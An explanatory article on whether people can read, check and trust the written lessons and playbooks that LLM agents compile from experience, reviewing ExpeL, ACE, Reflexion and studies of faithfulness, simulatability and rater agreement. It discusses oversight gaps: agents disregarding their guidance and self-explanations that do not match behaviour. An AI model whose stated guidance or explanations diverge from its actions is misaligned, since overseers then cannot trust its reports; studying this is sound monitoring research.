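# Can people read, check and trust what AI agents write down from experience?

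## How agents turn experience into written guidance

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps. It reads an observation, writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as a search query, a click or a line of code, and then reads the result. The environment can be a live website or a company's software, but much of the research uses simulated environments such as ALFWorld, a text-only household where the agent does tasks like chilling a tomato in the fridge. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome.

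What a language model learns in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that no one can simply read as knowledge. Developers can improve an agent by training it further, which changes the weights, but this takes a lot of computing, can damage abilities the model already has, and isn't possible for anyone who only rents a model over the internet. Since 2023, many researchers have used an approach that needs less computing. They leave the weights unchanged, which makes the model a *frozen model*, and have a language model write down in ordinary language what can be learned from past trajectories. The agent then reads this text before its next task. All of this text together is the agent's *guidance*. A single rule, tip or warning in it is a *lesson*, and a longer piece that describes a procedure for one kind of task is a *skill*.

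Anyone can open the file and read it. The developers of these systems often say this makes what the agent learned transparent. Whether it does depends on how the text is produced and how the agent uses it.

### From retries to lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. An Actor attempts a task, an Evaluator scores the trajectory, and a Self-Reflection model uses both to write a short diagnosis of what went wrong. The diagnosis goes into a memory that the Actor reads on its next attempt at the same task. An agent with this loop completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks across a dozen rounds of retries. However, the memory usually holds only one to three reflections, all about the task the agent is retrying.

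In *ExpeL* (short for Experiential Learning), Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted an agent to learn lessons that carry over from one task to another. The agent first works through a set of training tasks, with a limited number of retries on each, and writes a diagnosis between attempts, as in Reflexion. It saves every trajectory in a pool, including the failures. The retries produce more successes and, more usefully, pairs of trajectories in which the agent failed and then succeeded at the same task.

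Next comes the extraction of lessons. A language model goes through the pool with a list of lessons that starts out empty. (In the main experiments GPT-4 did this work, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did the acting.) Sometimes the model gets a failed and a successful trajectory for one task, and has to find what made the difference. At other times it gets a batch of successes from different tasks, and has to find what they have in common. After each helping it may issue up to four operations on the list:

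- ADD puts in a new lesson.
- EDIT rewrites an existing lesson, for instance to make it more general.
- UPVOTE endorses an existing lesson.
- DOWNVOTE marks a lesson that contradicts or duplicates others.

Each lesson has a count that starts at two. An UPVOTE or an EDIT adds one, a DOWNVOTE subtracts one, and the program deletes the lesson when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the count because even a successful trajectory can contain poor moves, and the model may draw bad lessons from them.

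The count goes up when the extracting model, reading further trajectories, agrees with the lesson. The procedure never tests whether the agent does better with the lesson than without it. A low count is ambiguous, since the model may have voted a lesson down because it was wrong or because the list already had one like it. The extraction prompt also forbids any mention of particular trials, so that the lessons stay general. A person who reads the finished list therefore sees advice and a number, but can't trace the advice to the episodes behind it.

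In the last stage, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its prompt now contains the full list of lessons and a few successful trajectories from the pool, which a search program picks for their similarity to the task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, the success rate was 39%, compared with 28% for the same kind of agent without lessons or trajectories. On ALFWorld, it was 59%, compared with 40%. When Zhao and colleagues tested the two additions separately, lessons alone gave 36% on HotpotQA and 50% on ALFWorld, and trajectories alone gave 31% and 55%. Both additions help, so someone who reads only the lessons misses the trajectories that also guide the agent.

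### Playbooks

Later systems keep more structure. The best-known example is Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which builds an evolving "playbook" of separate entries. A model that rewrites the whole text at every step can lose most of it, and ACE was designed partly to avoid this. Each entry has an identifier, separate counts of how often it proved helpful and harmful, and a small unit of content, such as a strategy, a concept from the field or a common mistake.

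The work is split among three roles, all filled by the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in the main experiments. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its input and marks which entries were useful and which were misleading. The Reflector reads the resulting trajectory and any feedback, such as the correct answer or a program's error message, and extracts lessons, over several rounds if needed. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or changed entries. A program that doesn't use a language model then merges them into the playbook. It adds entries with new identifiers at the end and updates existing entries in place, often only by incrementing a counter. Another step periodically compares the meanings of entries and removes duplicates.

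On AppWorld, a simulated suite of everyday applications such as email and a file system, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had access to correct answers during learning, and to 57.2% when it did not. ACE's counters reflect actual use more directly than ExpeL's votes, because the marks come from a model that has just attempted a task with the entries available. A "helpful" mark still records only the Generator's judgment that an entry contributed to a success, and does not show that the attempt would have failed without that entry.

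Other teams use different formats. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a body, and adds the lessons most relevant to the current task to the agent's system instruction. *AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives every rule a type, a statement, an example and a log of the episodes in which it was applied or changed. A model then compiles the rules into a manual.

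### The text is one input to the policy

All of these agents fit one short formula. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, write a version of it that lists raw trajectories and condensed lessons separately. With both under a single letter it reads:

y = π_θ([x; M])

Here x is the task, M is the guidance the system has retrieved for it, and the square brackets mean that the model receives both as one stretch of text. θ is the model's weights, and y is what the agent does. π is the *policy*, the rule that maps each situation to an action. In a task with many steps, x also includes everything that has happened so far.

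The formula shows that the transparency claim is right in the sense that everything the agent has learned is in the file. Learning changes M but not θ, so if the agent handles the same task differently after a month of experience, the difference must come from M, unless it is due to chance variation in the model's output. When an agent learns by further training, the change is instead spread over the weights.

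An agent's policy depends on both its memory file M and its model's weights θ, so the same file given to a different model makes a different policy. Shinn and colleagues likewise define a policy as the agent's memory together with a choice of model parameters. Reading M is therefore not enough to know the policy. A language model may follow a rule in its prompt, follow it only in some cases, interpret it in an unexpected way, or ignore it, whereas a program would execute each rule as written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that agents often disregard condensed lessons. The guidance also doesn't apply to most situations, and in those the weights alone determine how the agent responds.

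The AutoManual results illustrate how much performance depends on the model using the manual. With manuals of this kind, GPT-4-turbo completed 97.4% of the ALFWorld test tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo completed 86.2%. A reader who studied a manual carefully but knew nothing about the two models could not have predicted which tasks the weaker one would fail.

The agent does not always see all of its written memory, M. ReasoningBank, for example, retrieves only the items that look most similar to the current task. A person who reads the whole store therefore knows what the agent could have seen. An auditor would also need a record of what the program retrieved to know what the agent saw on a given occasion.

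### The transparency claim

Researchers who build these systems claim, with varying confidence, that people can more easily inspect what an agent learns when it is written in ordinary language. Shinn and colleagues suggest that learning through language might be easier to interpret than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards and tends to produce policies that nobody can interpret. When an agent uses tools in ways that people find hard to follow, they write, "self-reflections could be monitored to ensure proper intent before using the tool." Zhao and colleagues are more definite in the ExpeL paper. They list "inherent interpretability" first among their method's strengths, because lessons and trajectories are in natural language and users can inspect, change or remove harmful ones. The ACE researchers made the strongest claim, in written comments to the technology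 news site VentureBeat. They called their framework far more transparent because "a compliance officer can literally read what the AI learned". They added that lawyers, analysts and doctors could shape what an agent knows by editing its playbook, and that a company could remove outdated or legally sensitive information by deleting an entry.

These claims need different evidence. A compliance officer can read the text, and that hardly needs a study. The claim that reflections reveal an agent's intent before it acts is a strong one about the link between text and behaviour. The claim about deletion falls between these two. Deleting an entry certainly removes it from the input, but the behaviour may remain because the frozen model may have tended towards it from the start. The main experiments in all three papers measure how well the agents perform, and ACE's also measure cost and speed, but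 they do not test what a reader learns from the text.

Older work on interpretability gives reason to be careful here. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers called their models interpretable without settling what the word meant, and asked that any such claim specify a definition. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable", as the ExpeL paper later did, is a claim that still has to be verified. Their example is attention, the part of a neural network that weighs how strongly to draw on each word of the input. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of the network's decisions, until a series of studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected those decisions at all.

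Suppose a compliance officer at a bank opens an agent's playbook and finds the entry "Confirm the recipient before sending a payment." She may feel reassured, but her reassurance is justified only if several conditions hold, and any one of them can fail even when the others hold.

The officer knows what the words in the text mean, but to understand it she needs to know what the agent will do when a payment comes up, including in awkward cases, such as when the agent has paid the recipient before.

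The agent may confirm recipients because of this entry, but it might also do so without the entry, or read the entry and still send the money without confirming the recipient.

The text may mean different things to the officer and the agent. The officer takes "confirm" to mean asking the customer, but the agent might only check that the name appears in an address book. She would then be wrong about what will happen, even though she understood the sentence and the agent acted on it.

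A lesson can be wrong or unsafe even if an officer reads it accurately and the agent follows it exactly. The entry might rest on a single trajectory in which something else went wrong, or it might be sound for ordinary payments but harmful for urgent ones.

### Plausibility, faithfulness, source support and simulatability

*Plausibility* is how convincing the guidance looks to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with *faithfulness*, which in their field means how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They credit the distinction to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). They insist that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

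An explanation can help its users even if it doesn't reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They admit the case is artificial, but the same point applies to written guidance. A playbook could be pleasant to read and useful to the staff who work beside the agent without explaining much about why the agent acts as it does.

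The definition of faithfulness has to be adjusted for guidance. An explanation describes a decision, often after the fact. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose the moves in a game while a second model, trained on explanations from human players, put the strategy into words. Those words could be plausible and still have no part in the choice. Guidance can affect the action because it enters the input before the agent acts, and it is supposed to do so. For guidance, faithfulness therefore means how far the agent's behaviour causally depends on the content of the text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues define experience faithfulness in this way. The test is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the guidance with all else fixed. In the formula, this means replacing M with an altered M′ and comparing π_θ([x; M]) with π_θ([x; M′]).

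The word "content" matters in that definition because an agent might do better merely from having text in its prompt, whatever the text was about. It would then depend on having guidance without being faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is useless in practice, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. The same approach seems right for lessons, which may strongly influence an agent on one kind of task and have no effect on another.

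*Source support* is how well the trajectories a lesson was written from support it. It differs from faithfulness, which concerns what the text does once it is written. The ExpeL experiments give a hint of how much source support matters. When Zhao and colleagues gave the extracting model Reflexion's diagnoses in addition to the trajectories, success on HotpotQA was 29% instead of 39%, barely above the agent with no lessons. They suspect that some diagnoses contained hallucinations (made-up statements) that misled the extraction. Of the formats above, AutoManual's comes closest to letting a person check source support, because its logs list the episodes each rule passed through.

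A lesson can perfectly match the trajectories it came from and still be wrong. It may fail elsewhere if those trajectories were unusual, and it may also reflect a scoring error. ReasoningBank has a language model judge whether each attempt succeeded, without access to the right answer, so a lesson may accurately record the causes of a "success" that was actually a failure.

The meaning of *simulatability* has changed over the years. Lipton used it for a strict form of transparency in which a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He noted that even models considered clear, such as rule lists, lose this property when they grow too large. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into an experiment. In forward simulation,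 people receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", so they must predict its mistakes too. In counterfactual simulation, a harder variant, people also see the output and have to work out what change to the input would alter it. The predictive sense is now the dominant one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines the term as the degree to which someone who has a model's explanations can correctly predict its outputs.

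Only the predictive sense is useful for agents with guidance, because Lipton's version would require a person to work through θ by hand. Under the later version, a researcher can measure how well someone who has read the guidance predicts what the agent will do. This measure also comes closest to what the compliance officer wants. Asking her whether the playbook seems clear would probably be a poor substitute. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five methods of explaining the decisions of conventional classifiers and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them to simulate the model.

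People can score well at predicting an agent's behavior even if the written guidance influenced neither them nor the agent. Many of the tasks that agents perform are ordinary, and a sensible person can often guess the next step without reading any guidance. Suppose the officer correctly predicts that the agent will confirm the recipient. She may have relied on common sense, and the agent on habits from its original training, without either using the entry. To credit the text, a researcher has to show that people predict better with it than without it, and that the agent behaves differently when the text changes.

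## What people learn by reading the guidance

The most direct way to study an agent's guidance is to read it. In *qualitative inspection*, a researcher reads the lessons alongside the trajectories, looks for behaviour that a lesson might explain, and infers that the lesson caused it. This takes little effort and can reveal what a success rate doesn't show, such as an agent reaching the right answer by luck. The inference is difficult, though, because a lesson can fit what the agent did without having caused it.

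### A pan on the stove

Zhao and colleagues compared trajectories from agents with and without ExpeL's lessons, looking for possible causes of behaviour they had not expected. In one example, an ALFWorld agent has to cool a pan and put it on a countertop. The agent without lessons guesses that pans are on countertops, in cabinets or in drawers, searches there and fails. The ExpeL agent looks on the stove burners first, finds a pan on the second one and completes the task. Zhao and colleagues credit a lesson about considering an item's nature and "typical usage" when searching for it. The lesson includes the example of a pan, which is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer.

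The log doesn't show whether the pan lesson made the difference, though the fit is very close and most readers would probably accept the explanation. The ExpeL agent's prompt also contained successful trajectories from similar tasks, and one of those might have shown an agent taking a pan from a burner. Two other lessons in the list of 20 also advised starting with the likeliest places for the kind of item. To find out whether the pan lesson mattered, the researchers would have had to run the task again with only that lesson removed. They compared agents with and without the whole list, but they did not run this test.

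The paper's wording is mostly cautious. It describes one lesson as a "likely" influence and says another "possibly" encouraged the behaviour observed. The main text is firmer about the pan, saying the behaviour "emerged from" the lesson, but beside the log the paper calls the same lesson only a "possible" influence.

The "likely" case comes from a HotpotQA question about which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939. The agent without lessons gives up and answers that no information is available. The ExpeL agent, on its last permitted step, reviews what it has already found and correctly answers the Oklahoma Sooners. Zhao and colleagues credit a lesson to consider that the answer might be in earlier observations, and the agent's written reasoning closely echoes it. That is better evidence of the lesson's influence than an action that merely fits the lesson. However,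 the two agents had also searched differently. The ExpeL agent put the nickname in its first search and found a page about James Carlos McNatt, who played for the Sooners. McNatt doesn't appear in any of the other agent's published steps, so that agent may have had nothing useful to review. The lesson could explain why the ExpeL agent looked back, but finding the answer also depended on that first search.

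In the "possibly" case, an agent looking for a potato picks up a vase, notices the mistake and puts the vase back. The lesson credited for this advises reassessing the situation when an attempt fails or "does not progress the task". Advice this general would fit almost any recovery from a mistake. Zhao and colleagues add that agents without lessons sometimes noticed they had taken the wrong object but never put it back. That observation covers many runs, so it is decent evidence that agents with and without lessons behave differently, but it doesn't show that this particular lesson is the reason.

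### A mug and a desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues published a log of two attempts at one ALFWorld task, with the reflection the model wrote between them. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

On its first attempt, the agent plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. After searching the drawers it comes to desk 1, where the environment lists both a mug and a desk lamp. The agent takes the mug, then starts looking for a lamp, even though one is on the same desk. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It moves on to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. There is no lamp on desk 2, but the agent writes that it has found one, tries twice to use it, and fails the task.

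In the reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it will go there next time.

On the second attempt the agent goes straight to desk 1. It then writes out, word for word, its original plan to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. It takes the mug, writes the plan again, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

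When the agent stood at desk 1 with the mug in its hand, it only had to switch on the lamp. It failed because it overlooked that lamp and imagined another one on desk 2. The location that the model recorded in its reflection seems to have helped it succeed the second time. Shinn and colleagues instead blame the failure on inefficient planning. They write that the agent recognised the right order in its reflection and was then "able to correct its reasoning trace". But the log shows that the agent took the mug first both times, so a change of order can't explain why it succeeded.

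This is an interpretation of a single published log, and it has the same weakness as the story about the pan. The agent might have gone to desk 1 by chance. Running the agent again with the location deleted from the reflection would help settle this, as would a run with only the advice about order deleted.

If the interpretation is right, a person who read only the reflection would have learned the wrong thing, because its most prominent advice rests on a mistaken diagnosis and the agent didn't follow it. The useful part was a detail about one room, written in the same confident tone. A later step that drew general lessons from such reflections could easily make this worse. For example, ExpeL's ban on mentioning particular trials would force a model to drop the location, but the model might well keep the rule about order.

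### An hour of reading

These examples are short enough to check line by line, but guidance can grow much longer. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ACE, followed the guidance of an agent on AppWorld that used an earlier method called Dynamic Cheatsheet. In this method a model rewrites the whole text at every step. By step 60 the text had grown to 18,282 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of one.) As a rule of thumb, an English token is about three quarters of a word, and an adult reads about 230 words a minute:

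18,282 tokens × 0.75 ≈ 13,700 words

13,700 words ÷ 230 words per minute ≈ 60 minutes

This estimate is rough and probably too low for a reviewer. Playbooks for agents often contain code, which people read more slowly than prose, and checking a text takes longer than reading it.

At the next step, the model rewrote the text and cut it to 122 tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*, where "context" means the text a model receives as input.

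| Guidance | Length in tokens | Estimated reading time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | about 1 hour | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 | under half a minute | 57.1% |

A reviewer who had spent an hour approving the text at step 60 would have known almost nothing about the guidance in use one step later. She could have read the new version in half a minute, but the agent did worse with it than with no guidance. Zhang and colleagues describe only one such collapse, so we can't tell from this example how often it happens. They argue that any method in which a model rewrites the whole text carries this risk.

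ACE's separate entries make review much easier, because each one keeps its exact wording until an edit changes it. Someone who has already read the playbook can read only the changes. After a full rewrite, they have to read everything again, because the model may have dropped one sentence while harmlessly rewording another. A program that highlights differences is little help when nearly every line has new wording, and people are bad at noticing what is missing.

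Zhang and colleagues report that during one pass through 90 AppWorld training tasks, the Curator ran 124 times and wrote about 305 tokens of changes each time. By the arithmetic above, a person could read each update in a minute and all of them in about two hours. If a model had rewritten an 18,000-token text each time, each update would have taken an hour to read.

Reading only the changes has its own risks. A new entry may contradict an old one that the reviewer has half forgotten. When ACE removes duplicates, it could also delete an entry that differs from another by one important exception.

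Updating the playbook incrementally, as separate entries, helps the agent as well as the reviewer. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the agent scored 53.3% on average without a playbook, 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked incremental updates, and 70.3% with the full method.

### Long texts for models, short texts for people

Zhang and colleagues argue that people often benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with long, detailed texts and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. They conclude that a playbook should keep the details. Many methods that improve prompts automatically instead tend towards short, general instructions, which they call *brevity bias*. They cite work on prompts for writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing near-copies of one generic instruction to create tests that "ensure methods behave as expected".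 Anyone can understand this instruction, but it leaves out what a tester would need to know about the particular software.

Their results fit this argument. On AppWorld, ACE's average score was 13 percentage points higher than that of GEPA, a method that favours short prompts, when both had correct answers to learn from. In a separate analysis, the agent took in about 24,900 tokens per step with an ACE playbook, about 10,900 with a GEPA prompt, and about 11,300 with neither. But ACE and GEPA differ in much more than length, so the comparison doesn't show that length produced the gain. Zhang and colleagues also accept that some tasks don't need long guidance. They write that a few high-level instructions often work better for HotpotQA, and that a game with a fixed strategy may need only one rule.

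Evidence from software development suggests that written guidance can also make agents perform worse. Many developers keep an instruction file in their project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes an evaluation by researchers at ETH Zurich in which such files tended to reduce task success and raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. The evaluation did not isolate which features of the files caused these effects, so length is only one possible cause. According to the same paper, no controlled comparison has tested the popular advice to keep a CLAUDE.md file under about 300 lines.

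If Zhang and colleagues are right about tasks that need a lot of detail, the agent's best playbook will often be one that few people have time to read. A short summary for the compliance officer would not solve this, because the agent would still act on the long text and someone would have to check that the summary was accurate.

Length is also only a crude guide to how hard a text is to read. *Agent READMEs* (2025) measures both the word count of instruction files and their readability, on the grounds that agents may misunderstand a hard text and developers may edit it wrongly. Its measure of readability is Flesch Reading Ease, a standard formula that gives higher scores to easier texts:

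score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The formula doesn't measure meaning. "Confirm the recipient before sending a payment" has seven words and 14 syllables, and scores about 31, which is difficult on the usual scale. "Send it if the flag is set" also has seven words but only seven syllables, and scores about 115, which is extremely easy. Yet someone reading the second sentence in a playbook can't tell what to send or which flag to check. A good score therefore rules out long words and tangled sentences, but a reviewer may still not understand the instruction.

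### Choosing cases and coding them

The pan and the mug are single examples that researchers chose to illustrate a point. Inspection is more rigorous when researchers decide in advance which cases to read and what to record.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, did much of this for published skills, which developers share for use with many agents. They ran agents on 23 tasks with no skill and with each of six alternative skills, repeating each setup three times on each of three combinations of model and software. This produced 1,449 trajectories in 69 groups, one for each task on each combination. They first read the ten groups with the starkest contrasts, where one skill led to success in all three runs and another led to failure in all three. They later added groups with small or no differences to see whether the patterns still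 held.

A language model compared the skills with the trajectories and the finished work, and proposed patterns. For each pattern it had to supply evidence from the sources and possible counterexamples. Two of the researchers then checked the proposals. They distinguished three situations that are easy to confuse when reading a log:

- The skill lacked the necessary instruction.
- The skill contained the instruction, but the agent didn't follow it.
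- The agent worked out the necessary step for itself.

With these categories, a researcher can't credit a skill merely because its text resembles what the agent did. In one task, agents had to clean medical laboratory data recorded in mixed units. In a successful run, the agent opened the skill's reference file of clinical thresholds, removed the incomplete records, and converted the units for each measurement. The log shows the agent opening the file, so we know it consulted the skill. Even so, Cheng and colleagues claim only that certain features of skills are associated with success. The skills they compared differ in many ways at once, and they write that the effects of individual instructions still need controlled tests.

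A *coding scheme* is the list of categories that researchers apply to each case. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) presents one for CLAUDE.md files. The researchers drew up labels from the files' main headings, and two people then gave every file as many labels as it needed. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) describes a follow-up that sorted the contents of 2,303 instruction files into 16 categories. Schemes like these show which subjects the files cover, such as coding style or maintenance, but not whether the instructions are clear or whether agents follow them. Developers maintain these files, which may differ a good deal from lessons that an agent writes for itself.

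*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) uses a finer scheme that classifies single instructions. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of such files, about 24 per version, and classified them by three criteria. A person then checked 84 of the versions, sampled to represent the different groups in the collection. Of the 2,195 instructions extracted from this sample, 82 were not instructions, and the model had missed one. The extraction was therefore fairly reliable. The harder problem was that some clear instructions leave no trace in the finished work. A reviewer can understand "run the linter" (a linter is a program that checks code for common faults), but she needs the trajectory to tell whether the agent ran one, because the files it produced don't show this.

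### Whether two readers agree

A coding scheme is useful only if different people apply it the same way. Researchers usually check this by having two raters code the same cases independently. Ideally the raters are also *blind*, meaning they don't know facts that could sway them. For the pan example, a researcher could mix trajectories from agents with and without the lesson, remove the labels and the lessons, and ask raters to note where each agent looked first.

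Raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

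Suppose two raters read 100 trajectories and judge whether the agent followed a certain lesson:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Rater A: no | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 cases, so p_o is 0.88. But each rater answers "yes" 90% of the time. If they did so at random, they would both answer "yes" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both answer "no" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes p_e 0.82. Then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) lists the conventional bands, in which this is only "fair" agreement and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.6.

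The correction matters in practice. For *Commenting with Copilot* (2026), a study of the comments that students write to get code from an AI tool, a researcher labelled 200 comments without seeing the labels that a language model had given them. The two sets of labels agreed on 94.0% of comments for one question and 93.5% for another, but κ was 0.771 for the first and 0.927 for the second. These values imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74% of comments for the first question and 11% for the second.

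A few disagreements about a rare category can lower kappa sharply, even if the coders agree on nearly everything. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which audits a conversational agent against its instructions, two coders reached a κ of at least 0.65 on all but the two rarest of twelve categories. For those two, the study also gives a version of kappa that adjusts for rarity. With two possible answers, this version sets chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2p_o − 1. In the example above, it would be 0.76 instead of 0.33. Both numbers are correct, but they give very different impressions, so careful researchers also report the table of counts. This matters for agents because the cases a reviewer most wants to catch, such as an agent ignoring a safety rule, are likely to be rare.

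Reaching good agreement also takes a lot of work. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), coders who classified students' questions to an AI tutor needed eight rounds and 4,000 questions to reach a κ of 0.84. Trajectories are usually much longer than a student's question.

A high κ means only that the raters judged the cases the same way, and they may both be wrong. For example, two raters could read the log of the mug and the desk lamp, find the model's explanation as convincing as Shinn and colleagues did, and both record that the agent had followed its own advice about the order.

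## Tests of whether people understand the guidance

Researchers who inspect logs usually know the system well, so they have to test other readers to find out whether the guidance makes sense to anyone else. They can ask readers how clear the text is, or ask them to predict what the agent will do. They can also give readers the agent's task and see whether reading the guidance helps them do it better.

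These measures can give different results. A clarity rating depends on the text and the reader, while the success of a prediction also depends on the agent. The compliance officer may get better at handling payments herself by following a clear playbook, even if the agent ignores it.

### What a rating measures

In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to rate safety rules for agents. AutoSpec is a program that revises such rules using trajectories people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule combines yes-or-no tests that a program can compute. For example, one rule blocks a command that destroys files unless the files are temporary.

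Ten people with more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems compared these rules with explanations from a language model that classified the same trajectories. They reviewed four scenarios, two with agents that run code and two with household robots. For each scenario, they saw the trajectory, the correct label and both methods' explanations, then gave ratings from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

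| What participants rated | AutoSpec's rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how easily they understood why the method made its decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability: how easily they could modify the method to improve it | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust: how confident they would be using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. Ten people is a small sample, but the result is so lopsided that a larger sample would probably not reverse it.

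A bigger limitation is that participants did not have to predict anything. Ma and colleagues report that participants reasoned about what a rule would do in other circumstances, but the study did not score that reasoning. Participants also knew the correct label, and an explanation can seem clearer to someone who already knows the answer. The ratings may well be right here, because a program applies the rules exactly as written, so a careful reader should be able to predict what they will do.

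An agent's guidance is prose that a language model interprets, so it resembles the classifier more than the rules. Participants could follow the classifier's explanations fairly well, but they doubted that changing its prompt would have only the effect they wanted. A compliance officer who edits a playbook can't be sure of that either.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a stricter test called *counterfactual simulatability*. It checks whether a model answers new, related questions ("counterfactuals") the way its explanation would lead a reader to expect. For example, if a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?"

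In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and explained their answers. Language models then wrote ten new questions for each explanation. Three people looked at each new question and judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which it implied none, and calculated

precision = questions on which the model gave the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

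Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, where random guessing would score 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Readers would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Different people's ratings correlated at 0.388, so disagreement among the raters can't account for the result. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. A developer therefore couldn't find the explanations that help users predict the model's behavior by choosing the ones users found most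 plausible.

Precision alone doesn't show how much an explanation helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

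Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the evidence is weak, since two more correct answers in every hundred could easily be chance. The volunteers did better when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. Other explanations misled people with convincing details, which Hong and Roth say can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant reasoned that the model would also judge police officers' work dangerous.

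A gain of two points means more when there was little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether each of two similar patients has heart disease, and found normalised gains of 11% to 37%. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's volunteers gained (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 5%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different questions and models, and the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models rather than people.

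That last difference may matter a lot. Hong and Roth gave a language model the same yes-or-no prediction questions as their volunteers, and it agreed with the volunteers only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A developer who wants to replace human readers with a model should probably check each time how well the model agrees with people.

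Some explanations do harm, even though the average gain is solid. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

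### A prediction test for guidance

None of these studies had people predict an agent's behavior from lessons it had written for itself. Unlike the explanations above, such lessons are general and exist before the agent acts, but much of the method still applies.

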